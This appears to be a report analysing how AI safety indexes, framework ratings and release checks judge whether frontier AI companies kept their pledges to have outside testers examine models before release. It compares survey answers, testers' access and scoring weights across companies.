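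The institute's staff first gather evidence on each company's current flagship model from system cards, research papers, policies and interviews with company leaders. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also use press investigations and assessments by outside research groups. They send each company a survey, which in 2026 had 35 questions. The staff then arrange the evidence on grading sheets. Each sheet defines an indicator, explains why it matters, quotes relevant laws and codes, and has a column of facts for each company.

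The indicators fall into six domains, and external testing is part of Risk Assessment. Reviewers give each company a single letter grade for a whole domain, and not every reviewer grades every domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes seven reviewers assigning grades "across 37 indicators" in the 2026 edition, which could wrongly suggest that each indicator gets its own grade.

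The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may base the grade mainly on external testing and another on the company's own tests for dangerous abilities. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get the domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

This method lets experts use knowledge that a yes-or-no rubric leaves out. A reviewer can recognise, for example, that two weeks with an unrestricted model are more useful than two months with the public version. But the grades are hard to check because the institute, unlike Wang and colleagues, keeps individual grades confidential and gives no measure of agreement. A C+ could come from reviewers who all gave a C+ or from a panel split between B and D.

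### External testing on the grading sheets

Two of the six Risk Assessment indicators directly concern examination by outsiders, and a third covers bug bounties. The first, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", covers whether a company let outsiders assess its model before public release and how independently they could work. Reviewers are to consider the testers' affiliation, their access to the model, and their freedom to choose methods and to publish, which is a more demanding standard than either pledge sets.

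The table below lists the evidence from the 2026 edition's sheets and survey answers. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so testers can more easily find out what it can do. The last column gives the grade for the whole Risk Assessment domain.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Domain grade |
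|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, including the model's full written reasoning | Not stated | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, CAISI, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AISI | Helpful-only model | 2–3 weeks | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | 2–3 weeks | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio | Helpful-only model | Not stated | D+ |
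| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company said it had commissioned no such testing | – | – | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | – | – | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | – | – | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | – | – | F |

The number of outside organisations a company names is a poor measure of how much testing took place. CAISI, the US government's testing body and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, examined GPT-5.5 for both biological and cyber capabilities. Four of Meta's eight organisations (Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design and SecureBio) worked on biosecurity, including threat modelling, experimental design and interpreting results. Some of that work was advice on Meta's own tests. Anthropic named only UK AISI, but the institute tested the model's cyber abilities and separately looked for signs of misalignment,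 meaning the pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend.

OpenAI's entry names METR, which had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate the model directly because of limited capacity and a longer-term project it was already carrying out with OpenAI. A scorer who counted every organisation in the entry would wrongly credit OpenAI with a METR evaluation of this model. OpenAI's explanation in the survey makes it possible to avoid this mistake.

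The other indicator, "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", covers independent reviewers who examine the developer's own tests rather than testing the model themselves. They check whether the company carried out the tests as described, whether the tests were good enough and whether the results support the company's conclusions. METR's review of Amazon's results for Nova 2.0 Lite was partly of this kind, but the index doesn't cover Amazon.

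The entry for this indicator is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. OpenAI might dispute its entry. *Strengthening safety with external testing*, an OpenAI post that the company cites in its survey answers, describes outside assessors reviewing OpenAI's methods and evidence and identifying gaps, which OpenAI then addressed. The entry may still be right for GPT-5.5, because the post is about OpenAI's general practice and the sheet is about one model. But reviewers who read only "Not Mentioned" wouldn't learn that OpenAI had ever arranged such a review.

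The nine blanks don't show that anyone broke a promise, because neither pledge requires a company to have outsiders audit its internal tests.

### The 2026 survey

The institute emailed its survey on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had replied to the two previous surveys.

The heading of the section on external testing promises six questions, but a new one on independence brings the total to seven. They cover:

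- whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous abilities before public release, and which ones;
- how independent each organisation was;
- the deepest technical access any of them had;
- the longest period of continuous access;
- who could publish the findings;
- limits on how many queries testers could send;
- whether the company logged and kept the testers' interactions with the model.

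Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all seven questions. Meta answered three, and Anthropic answered two and referred the institute to its system cards and website for more. Z.ai said it had commissioned no testing, so the remaining questions didn't apply. The response count of five out of nine companies therefore overstates how much the institute learned about external testing.

The institute revised the survey to ask separately whether outsiders tested a model and how independent they were. Earlier editions had combined the two. The new question covers financial ties, governance ties and "material commercial dependency", such as an evaluator relying on the developer for much of its income. But the question about whether outsiders tested the model still covers only organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company. Read strictly, it excludes evaluators whom the developer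 pays, which would make the question about ties almost unnecessary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind evidently didn't read it that way, since both answered "yes" and then described payments.

OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed those three, along with Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, as having no governance ties. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), do not appear on any of these lists. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings.

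Google DeepMind said it pays its testers for their time and checks their independence beforehand, including their governance and commercial ties. It also said payment doesn't depend on their conclusions, but it didn't break this down by organisation. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank.

Meta's blank answer matters because the company named Scale AI as having tested the model's resistance to harmful requests. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Scale AI is still a separate company, so its work may count as external testing on a loose definition, but it clearly has financial ties to Meta. Meta's other seven evaluators may be more independent, but the survey responses aren't enough to tell.

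The reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind because payment from developers limits evaluators' independence, and faulted other companies for disclosing too little about governance ties and freedom to publish. They could make the first criticism only because the two companies had disclosed the payments. Participants in the Hiroshima process feared that rankings would expose candid companies to criticism in this way, although these two still got the joint highest grade.

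OpenAI and Meta reported giving at least one evaluator a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind turned off the safety filters relevant to each tester's field. The survey also listed two deeper levels of access, fine-tuning without safety restrictions and direct access to the model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while running). None of the three companies selected either, although the UK government had suggested in 2023 that external testers should be able to fine-tune models.

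OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest access they gave any one evaluator was more than two weeks but no more than three. Other evaluators may have had only a few days. All three companies that answered the question on query limits had raised the limits above those for ordinary customers, but none had removed them.

The answers on publication are the most useful part of the survey, because system cards seldom explain who decided what to include. OpenAI's evaluators can publish freely about tests they run after a model's release, but a confidentiality agreement requires them to get OpenAI's approval before publishing pre-deployment results. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include, though it lets evaluators check its summaries for accuracy. In its defence, OpenAI quoted METR's statement that the company's review of an earlier report hadn't led METR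 to change its conclusions or tone. Some results of government testing stay private because the government bodies prefer it.

Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Google DeepMind reported only that it writes its own summary and has the final say over it. Readers of Google DeepMind's model card are therefore less likely to find an evaluator's account to compare with the company's.

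The survey separately asks whether external tests finished before broad internal deployment, when many teams in a company start using a model. OpenAI answered that its tests finished afterwards, so staff were already using the model widely while outsiders were still looking for dangers. This is compatible with the pledge, which concerns public release. The Future of Life Institute wrongly states in its findings that only OpenAI disclosed this timing. The institute's own sheet for Meta includes the company's answer that its external tests finished before broad internal use.

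The survey is also relevant to Ee and O'Brien's question about which version outsiders get to test. Google DeepMind said it made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, and that its summary in the model card didn't mention them. Changes that small probably don't matter much, but without the survey the public wouldn't have known about them.

### Why a C+ is not a grade for external testing

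The Risk Assessment grades seem to put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind level, with Meta a full grade behind, but the sheets don't support the conclusion that Anthropic did more external testing than Meta. Meta named eight outside organisations and reported giving helpful-only access, while Anthropic named one. One reviewer remarked that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Anthropic still got a C+, and another reviewer praised the company's own evaluations of autonomous research, scheming and misalignment.

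This can happen because the other Risk Assessment indicators cover a company's own tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tried to draw those abilities out, its human uplift trials and its bug bounties. Excellent internal testing can therefore make up for a thin external programme. All nine companies have a blank for independent review, and none ran a human uplift trial on the model assessed, so most of the differences between grades probably come from the remaining four indicators, only one of which is external testing before release.

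External testing has an even smaller effect on the overall grade. If a reviewer weighted the domain's six indicators equally, going from an F to an A on external testing (4 points) would raise a company's domain score by 0.67 (4 ÷ 6) and its overall score by 0.11 (0.67 ÷ 6). By comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 overall. The reviewers may have given external testing much more weight than this, or hardly any, and readers can't tell which from the published grades.

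The wording of the grading scale adds to the difficulty. An A requires strong independent review, a B allows "limited external review", a C "little external input", and a D means "no external review". If external testing counts as review, Meta's D+ doesn't fit its entry. If only an audit of internal tests counts, no company had external review, and even a C+ looks too high. The scale also covers how well a company controls serious harms, so a company could get a lower grade for a more dangerous model even if it did the same amount of external testing.

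The four companies with an F (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no reported outside testing for these models. xAI got a D-, although its sheet lists no outside tester either. The difference probably owes more to internal testing, since xAI published some tests of its own, covering biology, cybersecurity and deception, while the other four published almost nothing relevant.

### How the evidence changed between editions

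The evidence on external testing has changed a good deal, which the domain grades do not show. In July 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (then listed as Zhipu) returned the survey, according to the answers the Future of Life Institute (2025) published. The third edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) combined survey answers with public documents on that edition's grading sheet for external testing, and did so again in 2026.

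| Company | Survey, July 2025 | Sheet, December 2025 | Sheet and survey, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five named testers | Nine named testers | Seven named testers |
| Anthropic | No reply | UK AISI and Apollo Research | UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Testers unnamed | Three named testers |
| Meta | No reply | No testing mentioned | Eight named testers |
| xAI | No testing commissioned | Testers unnamed | No reply; no testers specified |
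| Z.ai | Testing "intended", testers unnamed | A Chinese government research academy | No testing commissioned |

Meta changed the most. The institute found no mention of external testing for Llama 4, whereas for Muse Spark, Meta published a long safety report and named its testers in the survey. Meta may have tested Llama 4 externally without saying so, in which case part of the improvement is in disclosure. But a list of eight organisations and the subject of each one's testing is much better evidence than silence, even if Scale AI is excluded.

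Google DeepMind also became more open, naming three testers where it had previously named none. But the longest access it reported fell from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's mark could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the scorer cares more about transparency or the depth of testing.

OpenAI's nine testers in December 2025 included the red team of Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. This is another case of an outside tester with an obvious financial tie. The question on independence first appeared in the next edition. Microsoft isn't among the testers OpenAI named for GPT-5.5.

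The answers from xAI are the hardest to interpret. In July 2025 it said it had commissioned no external testing before release. By December it said it had done so for Grok 4, and reported giving testers a helpful-only model for more than five weeks. No other company on that sheet reported longer access. But xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody outside the company could ask them about the work. It then stopped answering the survey, and its system card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testing. The company may have ended its external testing, or it may have continued without reporting it.

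Z.ai's first answer also shows how multiple-choice surveys can mislead. The company ticked "yes, external testing was commissioned", then explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. It also reported more than three weeks of access and several publication arrangements, as though the testing had already taken place. In December it named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a Chinese ministry, and said the tests covered general safety issues. In 2026 it answered "no", presumably about GLM-5, but the list of models above the questions is left over from the previous edition and still shows GLM-4.6, the model the academy had tested.

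Grades are also hard to compare over time. Only four of the seven reviewers from 2024 were on the 2026 panel, and reviewers choose their own weights, so a grade can change because different people gave it. The number of indicators changed as well. Companies can also rise by being more open with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* says OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025 partly because OpenAI was more transparent, including by sharing information for the index. In the 2026 edition, answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing.

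### Claims the index cannot verify

The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. These limitations apply especially to external testing, because much of the detail on access, duration and publication comes from survey answers alone.

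The institute sends its survey only to developers, but some of their claims would be fairly easy to check with the testers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research as a tester of their 2026 models, and Apollo knows which version it received and when its access began. Confidentiality agreements might prevent it from discussing results, but a company could allow its testers to confirm the dates and the type of access.

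## Trackers and ratings of the Seoul commitments

Most trackers of the Seoul commitments grade the safety framework that each company promised to publish, whereas the assessors discussed so far tried to find out what companies had done. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The highest score was 34% and the median 18%. On the few criteria about external testing, the median company earned only about 2% of the available points.

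A scorer can grade a company's promise by reading its framework and judging how specific and binding it is, but grading its conduct requires finding out who tested a particular model, when, and with what access. A company might promise outside tests and then skip them, or hire outside testers for every model without having promised to. Meta seems to have done more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues found its framework "lacking third-party involvement across all activities", but in 2026 Meta named eight outside organisations that had worked on testing Muse Spark. Meta may have changed its policy in between, but the two findings are compatible even if it didn't.

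### Why the trackers grade frameworks

One defence of this approach is that the Seoul pledge was chiefly a promise to publish a policy. The deadline for publication was the French summit of February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised the commitments as a requirement to publish a safety framework by then. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a set of recommendations from the research group GovAI, lists three core initiatives that particularly needed progress updates at the summit, and external testing by companies isn't one of them. The three are the frameworks, an international scientific report on AI safety, and a network of government safety institutes.

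On this reading, a company that published a serious framework on time kept its word, even if it used no outside testers and said so. This is a good defence of the trackers, because anyone can check whether a document exists, while the companies hold most of the evidence about testing. It is a weaker defence of the companies, because they also affirmed external red-teaming in the preamble, and some readers took that part seriously. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes the signatories as pledging to conduct red-team testing and protect model weights, and mentions the frameworks only after that. The reading also doesn't excuse signatories that never published a framework.

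### Who published a framework

The companies on METR's list are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and Nvidia joined the commitments in February 2025, and the other ten are among the sixteen original signatories. The list omits the remaining six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) and two of the four later ones (01.ai and MiniMax).

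Stelling and colleagues instead list six signatories without a framework. Their list omits IBM and Samsung, although they don't score either company. Perhaps IBM and Samsung had published something that only some readers would call a safety framework. Among the original signatories, both counts include Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If these four still had no framework at the end of 2025, they missed the February deadline.

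The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies just after that deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gives each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy as written and, where there is evidence, as implemented. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies had an F. It also found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The ten included Mistral, which had no framework, but also Meta, which had published one that month, and xAI, which had published a draft.

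By the same count, six companies had fulfilled every component, but none got a grade above B-. The Midas Project thought risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could therefore fulfill every component and still get a mediocre grade for doing so vaguely. The components are a better guide than the letter grade to whether a company kept its promise.

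These grades don't appear to take external testing into account. The Midas Project described the promise as implementing "red line" risk evaluation policies. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models, but did not say in its announcement who would carry out the evaluations. A company's grade in the tracker, whether an F or a B-, is therefore not evidence of whether outsiders tested its models.

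The Midas Project planned to update the tracker as companies revised their policies. The grades it announced in February 2025 now mainly show where companies stood at the deadline. They predate xAI's final framework (August 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's (September 2025), and they don't cover the four companies that joined the commitments late.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

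SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's introduction to the ratings, put every company far below the "strong" level, which started above 4 on a scale that went up to 5.

The later ratings cover only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card may record something a company did once. Their example is Anthropic's open-ended red-teaming in 2022, which could have been a discontinued experiment. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. These are sensible reasons for a study of policy, but excluding system cards removed most of the evidence about external testing, because companies usually name their testers there.

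The score is a weighted average with several levels. Four dimensions each count for a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension has categories, most of which divide further, for a total of 65 criteria. The scorers give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, and one that it partly addresses with few details gets 25%.

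The scale is easy to misread because its higher levels refer to implementation. The definition of 100% includes the words "Implementation is exemplary", and when SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained the top score similarly. But the scorers read frameworks, so a company could get 100% for describing an exemplary practice it had never carried out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

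One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and another scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed everything. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, no two people scored the same frameworks independently, so there is no agreement rate from which to estimate errors. The researchers gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

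Some signs of uneven scoring remain. The company summaries describe Anthropic and G42 as each unique in committing to annual outside reviews. Google DeepMind's summary credits it for governance bodies that, according to the main text, its current framework no longer names.

SaferAI's instrument also overlaps with the AI Safety Index. A grading sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with the Index's July 2025 edition has risk identification criteria with the same numbering and weights as SaferAI's, so agreement between the two wouldn't be independent confirmation. Meta scores 33% for risk identification on that sheet and 23% in SaferAI's paper. The researchers mention framework updates during their analysis only at xAI and Google DeepMind, so the ten-point drop probably came from a change in the scoring rather than anything Meta did.

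### How much a promise of outside testing is worth

Three of SaferAI's criteria directly concern outsiders testing models. They cover whether, according to the framework:

- outsiders will search for unknown risks before a model's release (1.5% of the total score);
- outsiders will repeat the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, or run those tests instead of the company (0.75%);
- outsiders will do the same for tests of the model's safeguards (1.5%).

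Together, these make up 3.75% of the total. The criterion on capability tests has slightly less weight than the 0.83% given to whether a company has a "strong tone from the top".

For example, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for safeguard tests. In its framework, OpenAI commits to having third parties evaluate its safeguards if it deems this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available", so OpenAI decides whether a test is needed and whether any available tester is good enough.

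This criterion makes up 30% of a category on checking that safeguards still work. That category is 40% of the section on continuous monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the total is therefore:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%

OpenAI's 25% contributes 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 points to its overall score of 33. Deleting the promise would lower that score to about 32.9, and making the strongest promise the scale allows would raise it by 1.1 points to about 34.4. The increase would let OpenAI just match Anthropic, but only because their scores are already so close.

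The table shows each company's overall score and its scores on the three testing criteria. The last column shows how many points those criteria contributed to the overall score, out of a possible 3.75.

| Company | Overall | Search for unknown risks | Capability tests | Safeguard tests | Points from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.13 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.56 |
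| G42 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0.34 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.15 |

The median company got 0.075 of the 3.75 points, or 2%. A company that matched the industry's best promise on each criterion would get only 34% of these points, compared with 54% across the whole rubric. The companies' written promises about outside testing are therefore considerably weaker than their promises about managing risk in general, which are not strong either. This comparison is more useful for assessing external testing than any of the overall scores.

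On safeguard tests, Anthropic got 50% for committing to share evaluation materials publicly, while OpenAI got 25% for a conditional promise to work with external testers. Publishing the materials would make it easier for outsiders to repeat a test, but Anthropic's commitment doesn't require anyone to do so, or require the company to give anyone access to an unreleased model. A scorer who cared mainly about external testing might well score OpenAI higher.

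The criterion also doesn't count what OpenAI has done in practice. OpenAI reported that Gray Swan and FAR.AI had looked for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards, which is the kind of test the criterion concerns. Under SaferAI's rules, this wouldn't raise the 25% score, because the framework's wording would still leave the decision to OpenAI.

Companies can earn points for involving outsiders in other ways. The criterion on external auditors is worth 2.5% of the total. OpenAI got half of that, partly for requiring third-party stress tests of its safeguards, so its promises on testing count for somewhat more than 0.56 points. G42 has the highest score on auditors, 90%, for committing to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic has 75% for a similar commitment, but it limits the reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that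 kind of compliance without testing a model.

Two criteria, on outside verification of security measures and of safeguards, can only raise a company's total. The researchers count a company's score on these criteria only if it exceeds the company's average for describing and justifying its own measures, reasoning that convincing outside verification can replace detailed public promises. No company scored high enough, so the two criteria added nothing to any total.

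All twelve companies got 0% for letting external testers write their reports independently. This fits OpenAI's rule that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-deployment results. The criterion makes up less than 0.2% of the total score, so giving testers complete freedom to publish would barely raise a company's score.

### When companies rewrite their promises

Frameworks are most informative about external testing when companies change them. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the final version that August, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found that no commitment to external testing of safeguards remained, and lowered several of xAI's scores. Anyone can verify the change by comparing the two versions, without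 the company's help.

The change also fits the little that is known about xAI's conduct. The company reported outside testing of Grok 4, which it released before dropping the promise, but not of the later Grok 4.1. The revision is a stronger reason to suspect that xAI stopped outside testing than its absence from a system card would be on its own.

A framework score can also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with one that no longer commits the company to pausing development unilaterally, and explained why. That July, Axios reported that the AI Safety Index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". These changes concern pausing, not external testing, but companies could revise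 their promises about testers just as easily, and a tracker that compares a company's conduct only with its current framework would miss the change.

### AI Lab Watch

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, looked for public evidence that companies gave evaluators access to models before release. He reported what he found in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. In the first half of 2023, METR, under an earlier name, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but it seemed to have had no special access since then. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini models with outside groups that apparently included UK AISI. The testers were given a version already trained to behave safely, and they couldn't fine-tune it.

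At the time, Google DeepMind promised in its framework only to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties". A tracker of frameworks would have given the company little credit for that wording, though according to Stein-Perlman, it was the only developer with a recent example of external testing before release.

His checklist of good practice, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, sets a fairly precise standard for external testing. A company should offer its models to evaluators such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research before deployment. The evaluators should get at least a helpful-only version of the model, without the safeguards that normally operate while it runs, and preferably the ability to fine-tune it. The company should let them publish their results and ideally use those results in its own risk assessment. By this standard, the testing OpenAI describes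 for GPT-5.5 would do well on access but badly on publication.

Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard in 2025 with seven weighted categories. External testing is mainly relevant to the risk assessment category, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and makes up 27% of the total. The safety research category, worth 14%, includes giving outside researchers deep access to models. AI Lab Watch (2025) listed the following scores on 13 July.

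| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Boosting safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 44% | 68% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 29% | 56% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 32% | 37% |
| Meta | 5% | 1% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 1% | 15% |
| xAI | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0% | 8% |

These scores do not measure whether companies kept the Seoul pledge. The risk assessment scores, like the AI Safety Index's grades, cover a company's own evaluations as well as external ones, so a good internal programme could account for most of Anthropic's 44%.

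Including practice does change Meta's relative position. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but far below it on AI Lab Watch, which takes practice into account. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher score in the SaferAI ratings to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, since Meta made firmer promises on some subjects while Google DeepMind often left itself discretion.

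Stein-Perlman called the scores on particular criteria and the weights "largely judgment calls". When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he described it as mostly a collection of information. It is probably best used that way, because a note on which evaluator had access to which model is more useful for checking the pledge than a percentage that combines that information with a dozen other things.

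Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying he might return to it or hand it to somebody else, so it includes none of the models released since. In the last version, the risk assessment scores of Meta and xAI had risen from 1% to 6%, and OpenAI's from 32% to 34%.

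## Checking individual model releases

Scorers who cover a dozen companies can spend little time on any one model. A release check compares, date by date, what a single model's developer, its outside testers and the press said about it. The two best-documented disputes both involve the UK's testing institute. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, and the government has since declined to say which models the institute received. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published the first report 22 days later and took five months to disclose that the institute had received the model only after the public did. Such disputes become known because somebody complains, so researchers have also examined large numbers of releases and test reports. Harvard's Belfer Center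 found that developers had publicly documented a specific response to only 14% of the significant risks that outsiders reported.

### Building a timeline

The checker first establishes when the public could start using the model, whatever the developer called that release. The checker then collects the system card and every revision of it, sometimes from web archives, because developers may replace a card and take the old one offline. After looking for anything the testers published themselves and any statements the testers or developer made to journalists, the checker compares the resulting timeline with each sentence of the pledge.

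Testing dates show differences that a yes-or-no rubric misses. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a company the same point whether outsiders finished testing before the release or started afterwards. An account from the tester is just as useful, because being listed by a developer doesn't prove that an organization tested the model. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists METR, which did not evaluate the model.

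### The 2024 dispute over access for the UK institute

This dispute concerns a promise made before the Seoul commitments. On 2 November 2023, leading developers met ministers at Bletchley Park. The chair's statement, which the UK government published that day, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as present.

Official accounts differ on how firmly the companies committed to testing. According to a ministerial statement in UK parliamentary records, the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. The government also welcomed commitments to work with the institute to allow testing before deployment. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes a firmer version, in which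 the developers agreed to work with governments "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks". If "next iteration" means each company's first new model after Bletchley, as it seems to, that model should have gone to an independent tester.

On 17 April 2024, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology did not confirm to the Commons which models the institute would test before release. Politico published its article two days later. According to the committee's summary of that article, only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to unreleased models. The AI Safety Newsletter went further, writing that all three had failed to share their models before deployment. The two claims differ because a company with no new model to release could have granted no access without breaking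 a promise.

Anthropic didn't have that excuse. According to the newsletter, it had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without first giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but ..." He explained the lack of testing rather than denying it, which makes the claim about Anthropic fairly convincing. The claims about Meta and OpenAI rest only on Politico's reporting.

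The institute's own publications didn't establish whether companies had kept the Bletchley promise. It had confirmed in February that it was testing models, and on 20 May it released results for five models. But those models were already public, so it could have tested them without any special access.

The committee published its report on 28 May, a week after the Seoul commitments. It called the lack of access a concern "if true". It asked the government to state which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made or refused any changes. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. A full answer would have supplied almost everything needed to check a release.

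The government answered more than seven months later, on 10 January 2025, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response*. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the institute was working with multiple developers, but many of the details were commercially sensitive and the government couldn't publish them.

Politico's April report was out of date for at least one company by July 2024, when Anthropic told MIT Technology Review that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The report described the position in April, and citing it as evidence of a lasting refusal overstates what it found.

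The government has continued to withhold the names. In October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models and that it evaluated models both before and after deployment. A later question asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release. Narayan (2026) replied on 14 January that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. In May 2026, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister praised the institute for having "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models". "Engaged" could mean that the institute tested the models, but it could also mean that it only met with the companies.

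### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Gemini case is easier to reconstruct because several versions of Google's documents still exist. The other main sources are Fortune, TIME and a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | No safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | It had tested the model before release; a report was "forthcoming" |
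| 3 April | 9 | There was no report because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card, with no mention of testers outside Google |
| 28 April | 34 | Longer card, mentioning unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | Summaries of outsiders' findings, with the testers still unnamed |
| 29 August | 157 | Three named testers, plus UK AISI, which received the model after release |

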